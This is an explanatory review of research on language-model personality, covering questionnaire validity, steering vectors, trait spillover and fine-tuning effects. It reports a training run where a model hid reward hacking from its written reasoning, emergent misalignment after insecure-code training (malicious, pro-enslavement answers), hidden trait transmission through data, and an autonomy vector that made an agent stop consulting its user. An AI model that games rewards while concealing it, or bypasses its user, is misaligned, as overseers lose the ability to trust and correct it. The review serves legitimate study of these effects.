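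Their second experiment doesn't have this problem, because it changed the scores by a large amount. When prompted to be agreeable, the models rated themselves much more agreeable under all three prompting methods, but they gave in to the user's opinion about as often as before. One method produced no detectable change (*p* = .67), and the effect across the three was weak and inconsistent. Prompting for self-control likewise raised self-reported self-control but didn't change risk-taking in the card game.

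However, an agreeable person can still hold to a view about a moral dilemma, so the result doesn't mean that the prompt affected only the questionnaire answers. The prompts in Serapio-García and colleagues' experiment clearly changed the posts.

Han and colleagues also report that the self-control prompt lowered agreeableness and openness, which would be spillover, but their figures can't establish this. The figures come from a regression that uses all six trait scores to predict whether a set of answers came from a prompted model. Each figure therefore describes one trait with the other five held constant, so the figure for agreeableness could be negative even if agreeableness hadn't fallen.

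### Better questions, and comparisons between models

In people, a broad trait rarely correlates with a specific behaviour above about .20. A year later, much the same team therefore asked 11 models narrower questions about what they intended to do in the task itself, such as whether they meant to turn over cards carefully in a game (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*).

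When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers predicted behaviour about as well as people's stated intentions do. The correlations were .67 for honesty about confidence, .47 for giving in to the user and .22 for the card game. The strongest correlations for Big Five traits on the same tasks were .06 or .07. For stereotyping, the correlation was −.59, so stronger intentions to avoid bias went with more biased associations.

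But in a shared conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of the text it is continuing, and it may match them for that reason alone. When the researchers put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the link between answers and behaviour survived for honesty and stereotyping but disappeared for giving in to the user. This seems to be because giving in was not itself stable. A model that gave in once did not reliably do so again when the researchers repeated the same conditions in a new conversation, so no questionnaire could have predicted it. Stereotyping was almost identical each time. Giving the models a persona made their self-descriptions steadier from one conversation to the next, but their behaviour still did not match those descriptions.

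These experiments compare a model with itself, but someone choosing between models wants to know whether the one that describes itself as more careful is in fact more careful. Contreras tested this on 25 models from 17 developers. Since human traits might not suit models, he wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. The answers fell into five tendencies: responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging), deference (staying within the request and withholding judgement), guardedness (caution and refusals), boldness (originality and strong opinions) and verbosity (disclaimers, preambles and extra offers).

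Each model then answered each of 20 ordinary user requests five times, for a total of 2,500 replies. Three language models rated all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table shows how closely the measures agreed on which models had more of each tendency.

| Tendency | Self-report and human raters | Self-report and model judges | Human raters and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
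| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

With only 25 models, the individual correlations are imprecise. The interval for verbosity in the first column, for example, runs from −.18 to .70. But the interval for the average correlation runs from −.07 to .18, which rules out a moderate link overall. Noisy ratings don't explain the result, because the human ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of .55 or more. Some of the mismatches were large. Claude Opus 4.6's own answers placed it about two standard deviations below the average model in guardedness, but human raters placed it slightly above average.

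Multiple-choice situations do not solve the problem. Contreras wrote some of these too, and the models' ranking on them was unrelated to their ranking on questionnaire items about the same tendencies (average correlation −.07). *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) describes situations built directly from questionnaire statements, which made the two forms match more closely, but self-reports still predicted choices poorly across another 25 models and four traits.

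The two sides of the dispute have mostly measured different things. A questionnaire score is good evidence of what personality a prompt has told a capable model to express, but poor evidence of how models differ in behavior when nobody has given them a personality.

### What distorts the answers

Several studies that Contreras reviews found that models can answer differently when researchers rephrase an item or reorder the options. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) therefore checks whether each test's scores hold when its items are reworded without changing their meaning. Averaging over many versions reduces this kind of error but does not reduce a bias that affects every version.

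The most important such bias is towards favourable answers. Earlier work that Contreras cites found that models tend to describe themselves in socially desirable ways, and that more capable models do so more. The trait a questionnaire item measures is usually obvious, a weakness that *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) also examines. Han and colleagues found that instruction-trained models scored as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic than their base models. Developers train assistants to be helpful and pleasant, so some of that difference may be real, but the training may also have taught the models how a good assistant describes itself.

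Contreras started with 12 candidate tendencies, and the items that ended up under responsiveness came from 11 of them. He describes responsiveness as a broad "good assistant" factor. If training strengthens a model's description of itself as a good assistant, its scores on several traits will rise together. This could look like spillover between traits, even though the model may behave no differently. Flattering self-ratings can similarly make trait scores correlate in people.

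A single score also hides differences between situations. In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) studied two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They identified the internal units, called neurons, that were active more often when a prompt asked for a high level of a trait than when it asked for a low one. These neurons varied with the topic of the question. On a simplified map of the activity, two topics within one trait could be as far apart as two different traits. The comparison uses the most distant topics, so it shows how large the effect of a topic can get rather than its usual size. Still, a model that seems warm when answering questions about family life may not seem warm when answering questions about software.

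### A penalty that changed the words

Han and colleagues' agreeableness prompt changed how models described themselves but had little effect on one kind of behaviour. An accident at Google is a clearer case because words and behaviour moved in opposite directions.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. One such sign is a plan to reward hack, which means to earn a high score in training without doing the task, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty meant for reward hacking also penalized the model's written reasoning.

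According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features typical of hacking became 26 per cent more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

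If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. Someone who looked only at the vocabulary would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown, with about four times as many shortcuts going unmentioned.

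In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant. That is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, but it doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, which may have increased anyway as the model learned what earned a high score. The run was also small and did not feed into any released model, and a habit of taking shortcuts is narrower than a Big Five trait. But a developer who trains a model to sound more conscientious and then checks only how it sounds could miss the same kind of behavior.

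### Who plays the observer

Self-reports and observer reports also disagree in people, but less than they do in models. Friends and relatives of PEACH participants noticed some of the increase that the participants reported, although they were less sure of it. The correlation of .38 between people's questionnaire scores and the language of their posts is also far higher than the .09 that Contreras found between models' self-reports and human ratings, though the first figure compares people and the second compares models.

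Contreras notes that people's self-ratings agree best with observers' ratings on traits that are easy to see and attract little praise or blame. Verbosity fits that description, and it was the only tendency on which models' self-reports came close to the human ratings. Guardedness fits less well, since the human raters judged it more reliably than any other tendency but self-reports did not track it at all. Contreras suggests that training rewards caution, so models describe themselves as careful whether or not they are. Claude Opus 4.6 is a counterexample, because it described itself as much less guarded than average. Perhaps some developers value caution while others care more about avoiding too many refusals.

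A model's observers are the people who rate its replies to open-ended requests without seeing its self-report. They have one advantage over a participant's friends, because researchers can shuffle the replies from before and after an intervention so that raters don't know which is which. Some of the PEACH observers probably knew what change to expect. But a friend has seen someone in many situations over years, while Contreras's raters saw only single replies to 20 kinds of request.

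Most researchers prefer to use a language model as the judge because it can rate thousands of replies cheaply. In Contreras's study, the model judges agreed reasonably well with people (.51), but they had biases. Their verbosity ratings followed word count much more closely than people's did (.87 versus .44). They also agreed with the models' self-reports on responsiveness more than people did, although this was a single test that only just reached significance (*p* = .04). The judges' ratings and the models' self-reports may both reflect the same picture of how a good assistant sounds. If so, a study that checks one model's self-description only against another model's ratings could find agreement where a study with human raters would not. The same problem could affect steering experiments such as Wei and colleagues', which relied on GPT-4o to score how strongly each reply showed a trait.

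Even a human rater sees only what the model writes. For traits that concern work, such as conscientiousness, it is better to check the work itself. Google's researchers caught the unmentioned shortcuts because they examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. A developer who wants a more careful coding assistant could count, before and after the change, how often it skips a test or reports an unfinished task as finished.

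## Steering one trait inside a model and watching the others

Nobody has run the full experiment on spillover in people, which would require a separate programme for each of the five traits and measurements of all five traits every time. The same experiment in a language model needs only five steering vectors and one set of tests. Nobody drops out, and the model without a vector is an exact control. But results so far vary widely, from side effects a tenth the size of the intended change in some studies to three times its size in one.

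### How to make a steering vector

Suppose researchers want a vector for nervousness. They collect several hundred texts that a nervous person might write and several hundred that a calm person might write. A model processes text in a series of layers, each with its own activations, so they pick a layer, record its activations for every text and average them within each group. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

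v = average activation on nervous text − average activation on calm text

While the model writes, they multiply the vector by a strength and add it to the activations at that layer:

new activation = old activation + strength × v

Averaging removes what the texts don't have in common. One nervous text may be about an exam and another about a flight, but these topics cancel out if the calm texts cover them too. Anything else that differs between the two groups stays in the vector. If the nervous texts also contain more slips and forgotten details, the vector will also represent some carelessness.

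Real activations consist of thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show what happens next.

| Text | Average activation |
|---|---|
| Nervous | (3, 1) |
| Calm | (1, 1) |
| Careless | (2.6, 1.8) |
| Careful | (1.4, 0.2) |

The nervousness vector is (2, 0) and the carelessness vector is (1.2, 1.6). Both have a length of 2. Researchers measure how far two vectors overlap by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions:

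cosine = (2 × 1.2 + 0 × 1.6) ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.6

Adding the nervousness vector at a strength of 1 therefore also moves the activation 60 per cent of the distance from careful to careless.

Researchers can remove the overlap by subtracting the part of the nervousness vector that lies along the carelessness vector. That leaves (1.28, −0.96), which is at right angles to the carelessness vector but moves the activation only 1.28 units towards nervousness instead of 2. In general, the remaining share of the push is 1 minus the square of the cosine, or 64 per cent here. Restoring the full push requires a longer vector, and large pushes tend to make a model write nonsense.

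All of this describes the activations at one layer. Whether the model then writes careless text depends on how the later layers process the change, and researchers can find out only by testing.

### Steering against prompting in 14 models

Blas and colleagues ran the broadest test of Big Five steering so far, on 14 models from four families, with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. For each trait, they had a language model write short first-person statements and kept 500 that expressed the trait and 500 that expressed its opposite. They presented each statement to the model under study as its own answer to "Tell me about yourself", and built the trait's vector from the resulting activations.

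They also built vectors from the activations when the model answered "Yes" or "No" to whether a statement described it. In open-ended situations, these did much worse than the vectors built from full statements, which had the strongest effect in 89.5 per cent of comparisons. No kind of yes-or-no vector had the strongest effect in more than about 2 per cent. The gap was smaller on a 120-item questionnaire, at 47.3 per cent for the full-statement vectors and 28.6 per cent for the best yes-or-no vector. One of the yes-or-no vectors used the same subtraction of averages as the full-statement vectors, so the choice of text seems to matter more than the arithmetic.

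The researchers measured steering strength in units of half the distance between the two averages. At each layer, they raised the strength step by step until the replies stopped being fluent, then kept the layer and strength that moved the trait furthest. The best layers were generally near the middle of the model.

The comparison with prompting used an established method called Personality Prompting. GPT-5.1 rated the models' short replies to situations. Each method's score, out of 10, combined how high and how low it could push the traits. Steering beat prompting in 11 of the 14 models, by 3.6 to 16.4 per cent. All three exceptions were Gemma models. In the largest of them, prompting scored 9.0 and steering 7.5, and in the smallest the vectors hardly worked. Using a prompt and a vector together beat either method alone in 13 models.

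Earlier work with very similar vectors found that prompting worked better than steering. Blas and colleagues attribute their different result to a wider search, since earlier teams tried only a few strengths and could easily have missed the best one. If so, steering's advantage depends on an extensive search for the right setting.

### What the leakage score leaves out

Blas and colleagues then measured all five traits at ten steering strengths, from zero up to the best one, in the 13 models where steering had worked. The target trait rose or fell in a roughly straight line in 96 per cent of cases, compared with 56 per cent for the other traits.

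To summarise the side effects, the researchers correlated the target trait's scores with each other trait's scores across the ten strengths. For each pair of traits, they averaged the correlations from pushing the target up and pushing it down, then took the absolute value. The average over all pairs, called the leakage score, was 0.4 in Qwen3-8B and 0.7 in Gemma 3 12B, for example.

These numbers come from correlations, so they reflect how consistently the traits move together, not how far. Blas and colleagues conclude from them that each vector affected its target most. That is plausible, since they chose every layer and strength to move the target, but a leakage score below 1 can't establish it.

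They also kept only the trends that were close to a straight line, with an R² of at least .75 (an R² of 1 is a perfect line). A trait that doesn't move usually drops out because it shows no linear trend, so the average covers mainly the traits that did move. A trait that moves a long way along a curve can drop out too. And if two traits both follow steering strength that closely, their correlation with each other must be at least .5 in size, so every correlation that goes into the average is already fairly large.

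Averaging the correlations from the two directions can hide a side effect. Suppose openness rises whether extraversion is pushed up or down. The correlations might be .9 and −.9, which average to zero even though openness rose both times. The leakage score is therefore too high for some kinds of spillover and too low for others.

The signs of the correlations are more informative. The researchers checked whether traits moved together as the two metatraits, stability and plasticity, predict. A pair of traits passed only if every correlation left after filtering had the predicted sign, no matter which of the two traits they steered or in which direction.

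| Pair of traits | Corrected correlation in people | Models that matched, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | .43 | 10 |
| Neuroticism and agreeableness | −.36 | 9 |
| Extraversion and openness | .43 | 4 |
| Neuroticism and conscientiousness | −.43 | 1 |

No model matched on all four pairs, but 24 of the 52 results (46 per cent) did match. If the signs were random, a pair with all four correlations would match only one time in 16, or one time in four if pushing a trait down always mirrored pushing it up. So the models reproduce part of the human pattern. Surprisingly, neuroticism and conscientiousness matched in only one model, though they are among the most strongly related traits in people.

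### Side effects from a tenth to three times the main effect

Another study did find a link between neuroticism and conscientiousness. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made separate vectors for the two ends of each Big Five trait, including "nervous" and "calm" for neuroticism and "dependable" and "careless" for conscientiousness. They describe the vectors as approximately orthogonal, or nearly at right angles, which would put their cosines near 0. But the cosine was 0.75 for calm and dependable, 0.64 for outgoing and careless, and 0.60 for nervous and careless. The researchers think these overlaps reflect stereotypes in the model's training text, such as the idea that calm people are reliable.

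They tested one of these pairs in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GPT-4.1-mini scoring the replies from 0 to 100. Adding the nervous vector at a strength of 2 raised nervousness from 13.0 to 96.8 and carelessness from 2.8 to 18.2. Carelessness therefore rose only 18 per cent as much as nervousness, much less than a cosine of 0.60 might suggest. Adding the careless vector at a strength of 1 raised carelessness to 83.8, so the model was capable of writing much more carelessly.

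In another test, Feng and colleagues held an outgoing vector fixed and varied a compassionate one. Agreeableness changed about nine times as much as extraversion. They take this as evidence that the two traits are causally independent, but one pair is limited evidence for that claim. Agreeableness also started near the top of the scale, at 91 out of 100, so even the intended change was only about 5 points per unit of steering strength.

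Side effects also added up when vectors were combined. The nervous vector at a strength of 1 raised carelessness by 7.7 points, an inventive vector raised it by 0.7, and the two together raised it by 8.4. A developer who builds a profile from five vectors could therefore get a small side effect from each, though some might cancel out.

The results were very different when researchers steered a model that could act. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) — 

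subtitled "One Agency Axis, Not Five Traits" — covers five working habits, including autonomy, persistence and the handling of risk. The model could search the web, run code or put a question to the user. Without steering, 78 per cent of its tool calls were questions to the user. With the autonomy vector, that fell to 5 per cent, and running code rose from none of the calls to 48 per cent. But every vector mainly raised autonomy and lowered deference, whatever its target.

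| Vector | Change in its own trait | Change in another trait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassionate | 5.3 points per unit of strength | Extraversion, 0.6 points | 0.11 |
| Nervous | 83.8 points | Carelessness, 15.4 points | 0.18 |
| Persistence | *d* = 0.52 | Autonomy, *d* = 1.29 | 2.5 |
| Handling of risk | *d* = 0.40 | Autonomy, *d* = 1.29 | 3.2 |

The vectors in the last two rows did not work as intended. The persistence vector made the agent somewhat more persistent, but the agent also largely stopped consulting its user. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* attributes this to a single disposition to act that all five vectors share. The measures may also overlap, since an agent that doesn't stop to ask questions will tend to look more persistent.

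### Pulling the directions apart

If overlap between directions causes spillover, separating them should prevent it. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, found directions that hardly overlapped to begin with. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. They then used regression to find the direction in the model's activations that best predicted the characters' scores on each trait.

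The method probably explains part of the low overlap. Subtracting averages keeps every difference between the groups, so if the disagreeable characters are also disorganised, the vector contains both traits. Regression instead finds what best predicts one score and tends to discount what the traits share.

These directions were good at detecting traits but not at changing them. When the model had to choose five of ten statements about itself, steering moved its choices from introverted to extraverted. The researchers saw little effect in open-ended answers, so the directions' low overlap is not much use for shaping what the model writes. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect even on the forced choice.

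Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about the geometry. They found that three underlying components accounted for 93 to 96 per cent of the variation among the five trait directions in each of four models, and concluded that the traits share a small common space. Their method first subtracts the average direction, which leaves only four components, so three would account for about 75 per cent of the variation even if the five directions were completely unrelated. The reported figures are therefore less striking than they sound, though still well above that baseline.

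To filter out noise, Bhandari and colleagues then kept only the part of each direction that lies in this shared space, and steered with that. This worked well in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where questionnaire scores differed by an average of 2.64 points on a five-point scale between steering a trait up and steering it down. But this comparison covers only the steered trait, so it doesn't show how far the other four moved.

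Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, propose a way to separate overlapping directions. They argue that vectors interfere because researchers make each one from the activations of an unsteered model. Once the first vector is active, the later layers produce activations unlike those used to make the second.

Their method, Sequential Adaptive Steering, makes the vectors one after another. They train a simple classifier to tell text high in the first trait from text low in it, and use the direction it learns as the first vector. For the second trait, they train a second classifier on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations already shifted by the first vector at random strengths, so it has to find a direction that works whether or not the first vector is active. The third classifier has to handle shifts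 from both earlier vectors, and so on. The resulting vectors overlapped much less than vectors trained separately.

In the main test, the researchers tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable, all at once. GPT-4 scored its answers from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how hard the text is to predict, and it rises when a model becomes incoherent.

| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
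|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Vectors made separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Vectors made in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

The separate vectors nearly tripled perplexity and barely changed the traits. The sequential ones changed all three substantially, at a smaller cost.

The test shows that a developer can set several traits together, but it provides less evidence about spillover because these figures leave out openness and conscientiousness, which Hoppe and colleagues wanted to keep unchanged. The answers were also short self-descriptions responding to questionnaire items, and such descriptions can change without any change in how a model behaves.

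*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* takes another approach, 

which the 2026 paper contrasts with adding separate vectors together. It extracts one direction for the whole combination of traits, then checks how much of it the single-trait directions can explain.

### Traits that a model already shows

Interference also depends on which traits researchers combine. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, made vectors for 53 traits in two models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The traits included the Big Five, hyperbole, a therapist's empathy and a schoolteacher's patience. A language model scored how strongly the replies showed each trait, from 0 to 100.

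Zeng and colleagues call a trait natural if the model scores at least 70 on it without steering and steering adds no more than 10 points. They call a trait steerable if the model starts below 70 and gains at least 10. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models, and steering raised them by only 2 to 4 points on average. Hyperbole gained the most in both models. Impoliteness and making up facts also had some of the largest gains in Qwen3-8B, as did flattering the user in gpt-oss-20b.

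The researchers think training has turned the natural traits into defaults, and that steering mostly brings out departures from them. Of 17 traits of a therapist, six were natural, and a psychologist had independently marked all six as desirable.

This is partly because a trait that starts at 95 can't gain more than 5 points. The way researchers make the vector may also matter. The vector points from the activations for text that lacks the trait toward those for text that has it, and a model that already writes dependable text starts close to the latter. Adding the vector then pushes its activations beyond the examples, where more of the vector may not mean more of the trait.

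In Feng and colleagues' study, steering lowered dependability and calmness but did not raise them. Adding the dependable vector left dependability at about 93 out of 100, while subtracting it lowered the score to 69. Calmness stayed at about 96 in one direction and fell to 55 in the other. Making an assistant more conscientious is therefore harder than making it less so. The tests may also be too easy to show an improvement, since the judge already gives an ordinary reply 93.

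A few traits were hard to steer for another reason. Because gpt-oss-20b refused to write examples of "evil" replies, Zeng and colleagues had no average for those replies to subtract from when computing the vector. They instead took the vector from a version of the model that someone else had fine-tuned to stop refusing such requests. Adding it to the original model brought the average evil score to 62.

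They also added vectors two at a time in Qwen3-8B, for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits, and compared each trait's score with its score when its vector was added alone. They counted a drop of more than 20 points as a loss.

| Pair | Both traits held up | One lost out | Both lost out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits (3 pairs) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable (48 pairs) | 26 | 22 | 0 |
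| Two steerable traits (120 pairs) | 35 | 45 | 40 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that natural traits act as anchors, because both traits lost out only when both were steerable. That may be right, but a natural trait doesn't depend on its vector for its high score, so it has less to lose. The researchers also added both vectors at full strength, which is a very large push, so some of the 40 failures may come from its size rather than from conflict between the traits. Adding random vectors of the same size would show how many, but Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not do this.

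### What steering costs in ability

Bhandari and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct two standard tests while steering each trait up and down. On MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects, the unsteered model got 69.3 per cent right. The effect of steering ranged from a loss of 2.2 points, with lower openness, to a gain of 0.5. On ARC-Challenge, a set of harder science questions, the unsteered model got 84 per cent. It lost 6 points with either lower openness or higher extraversion, and gained 2 with higher neuroticism.

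Bhandari and colleagues call performance stable, and the MMLU results support that. The ARC results are hard to interpret because the paper reports using 500 questions, but every score is a multiple of 2 points, as it would be with 50. If the number was only 50, the largest drop amounted to three questions, and the test could have missed a real loss in performance.

In Hoppe and colleagues' study, scores on two other tests, one of common misconceptions and one of common sense, did not change after sequential steering, but perplexity rose by nearly half. A model can apparently keep its knowledge while its writing gets worse, and a multiple-choice test won't detect that.

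Steering may also affect safety. Feng and colleagues tested their model on a set of harmful requests, and without steering it complied with 25.3 per cent of them. The inventive vector raised that to 29.8 per cent and the careless vector to 29.1 per cent, while the nervous vector lowered it to 21.1 per cent. None of these vectors is obviously related to harmful requests. The changes are small enough that chance may account for some of them, but a developer who steers for creativity would have reason to check whether the model complies with more harmful requests.

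### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from treating overlap between directions, which the cosine measures, as if it were spillover, which is a change in what the model does. Nervous and careless had a cosine of 0.60 but a side effect of 18 per cent. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) similarly reports that, across 50 behaviours, the distance between the two averages did not predict how well the vector worked.

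Comparing vectors two at a time can also mislead, because it can miss most of what one group shares with all the others combined. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) covers several groups of vectors that change how a model describes its own attitude to risk. Vectors based on Big Five profiles kept 76 per cent of their effect, on average, after removing whatever they shared with any one other group, but 33 per cent after removing everything they shared with all the other groups together.

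In the same experiments, the directions that change a model's self-descriptions were separate from those that change its risky choices. A study that scores questionnaire answers and one that counts tool calls may therefore be steering different things, even if the trait has the same name in both. This could explain why side effects looked modest in written replies and very large in the agent, although the two studies also used different models, traits and kinds of vector.

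Steering strength varies just as much. Feng and colleagues used strengths of up to twice the distance between the two averages, and Zeng and colleagues up to two and a half times. Blas and colleagues' best setting for openness in Gemma 3 12B works out to four times. Frising and Balcells, who saw little effect in open-ended text, added their vectors only at the last token of the prompt, while the other teams kept adding them as the model wrote. The side effect as a share of the main effect also depends on strength. For nervousness and carelessness, it was 24 per cent at a strength of 1 and 18 per cent at 2.

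A vector's effect also depends on the layer where it is applied. With Feng and colleagues' careless vector at the same strength, carelessness reached 84 at layer 20 but only 18 at layer 25. To compare side effects fairly, researchers would have to adjust each vector's strength until all the target traits changed by the same amount, then report how much each of the other traits changed.

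## Training a model towards a trait or character

Chatbot companies rely heavily on fine-tuning to shape how their models behave. Fine-tuning can cause a different kind of spillover than steering vectors do, because each training example is a complete answer and the model may learn any of the answer's other features along with the trait.

### From example answers to changed weights

In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest method, developers collect prompts and answers that show the trait they want. At each point in an answer, a training program compares the model's probabilities for the next word with the word that follows. Suppose an answer includes "I'm so sorry", and after "I'm so" the model gave "sorry" a probability of 0.10. The error, called the loss, is −ln(0.10), or 2.30. The program works out which way to adjust each weight to reduce the loss, and changes all the weights very slightly.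 If "sorry" now has a probability of 0.12, the loss has fallen to 2.12. The program does this for every word in thousands of answers.

Most of the studies below use a cheaper version called LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

new weights = old weights + scale × B × A

Here A and B are thin tables of numbers. A square table of weights with 4,096 rows holds 16.8 million numbers, and a LoRA of rank 8 for that table trains only 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many.

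This procedure doesn't specify which feature of the example answers the developer cares about. Any change to the weights that makes those answers more likely reduces the loss. The same weights produce the model's answers to every other prompt, so training on one kind of question can change its answers to other kinds.

### Warmer answers with more mistakes

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained models for one desirable trait, warmth, and measured what else changed. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite all 3,667 of the chatbot's replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then fine-tuned five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. Human raters found the trained models warmer.

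The warm models also got more facts wrong when tested on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The original models had error rates of 4 to 35 per cent, and warmth training raised these by 7.4 percentage points on average. For some questions, the researchers added a sentence in which the user expressed a feeling or a mistaken belief, such as thinking that London is the capital of France.

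| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Question and any emotion | 8.9 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract gives the increase as 10 to 30 points, but no average in the main text is above 12.1. The warm models made about 7 points more errors even when the user stated no belief, so only roughly 4 of the 11 points for false beliefs come from an extra tendency to agree with the user.

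Several checks make it likely that warmth itself caused the increase in errors. The most useful was to train three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, direct and without emotion. Their error rates ended up between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than before, so fine-tuning on this material does not by itself make a model less accurate. Warm replies were shorter (734 characters against 877), but the error rate was still 7.0 points higher after adjusting for length. Prompting for warmth, without training, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

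Warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only these tests would have missed the problem in four of the five models.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models learned the link between warmth and errors from people, who often soften the truth to be kind. That would explain why the errors got worse when users expressed sadness. However, cold replies may differ from warm ones in more than warmth. A blunt style could itself improve accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show which part of a warm style causes the errors. The study also didn't measure the models' other traits, so we can't tell from it whether the warm models became more extraverted or less conscientious.

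### Insecure code and a malicious assistant

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stranger case of spillover. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as intended. But it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, recommending violence, praising Nazi ideology and asserting that AI should enslave humans. On eight open-ended questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people, compared with none of the original model's. The newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50 per cent of the time after the same training. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

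In their controls, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. Training on the same insecure code did little harm when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Since the code was identical, the effect apparently depended on what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it.

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, proposed one explanation, the persona selection model, which Costa and Vicente (2026) summarise in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. On this account, a language model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character, and later training selects one of them, the assistant. Further examples can change which character is selected. Suppose the odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of an honest assistant over a malicious one,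 and that the honest assistant leaves an unmentioned flaw in 1 per cent of its code and the malicious one in 50 per cent. Each flawed example then multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 50, so its probability is 34 per cent after one example and 96 per cent after two. But if the user asked for the flaw, the odds hardly change, because both characters would supply it.

Training does not literally do this calculation, and the result is too extreme. By this calculation, no honest assistant should be left after 6,000 examples, yet four out of five of GPT-4o's answers were still acceptable. Much of the training must have gone into a narrower habit of writing flawed code. Still, other work supports the idea that a character is involved. Betley and colleagues cite a study that found a "toxic persona" feature in a model's activations. The feature became stronger after training on insecure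 code and was then active on unrelated questions.

Neither the amount of training data nor the size of the change to the weights seems to be the obstacle. Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 LoRA, which would mean 8,192 numbers for the table of weights described above. Training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips had similar effects, with up to 40 per cent of answers misaligned. Stopping the training early did not look promising either. Betley and colleagues found that misalignment in a smaller model grew steadily as it learned to write insecure code, and they found no point at which it had learned only the code.

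Inspecting the training examples may not stop a model from picking up an unwanted trait. In one experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned.

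### Whether the characters blur

Costa and Vicente argue that training on insecure code also damages a model's ability to play different characters, which should remain intact if the training only selected a worse one. They asked four models to answer a 30-item moral questionnaire in the role of 100 different people, such as a senior tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and repeated every question ten times. They compared the models' answers before training, after training on insecure code and after training on secure code.

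Models trained on insecure code gave more extreme answers. For GPT-4o, the share of ratings at either end of the scale rose from 19 per cent to 73 per cent after training on insecure code, and to 48 per cent after training on secure code. Answers also became less stable when the same character got the same question again. Stability, measured as 1 divided by the typical spread of the repeated ratings, fell by 75 per cent on average, which means the spread became about four times as large. GPT-4o showed the same pattern on a Big Five questionnaire, where its stability fell by 77 per cent.

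A loss of general ability is unlikely to explain this, since none of the four models clearly lost accuracy on a knowledge test. GPT-4o also made no mistakes when it had to look up numbers in a table and reply in the questionnaire's format.

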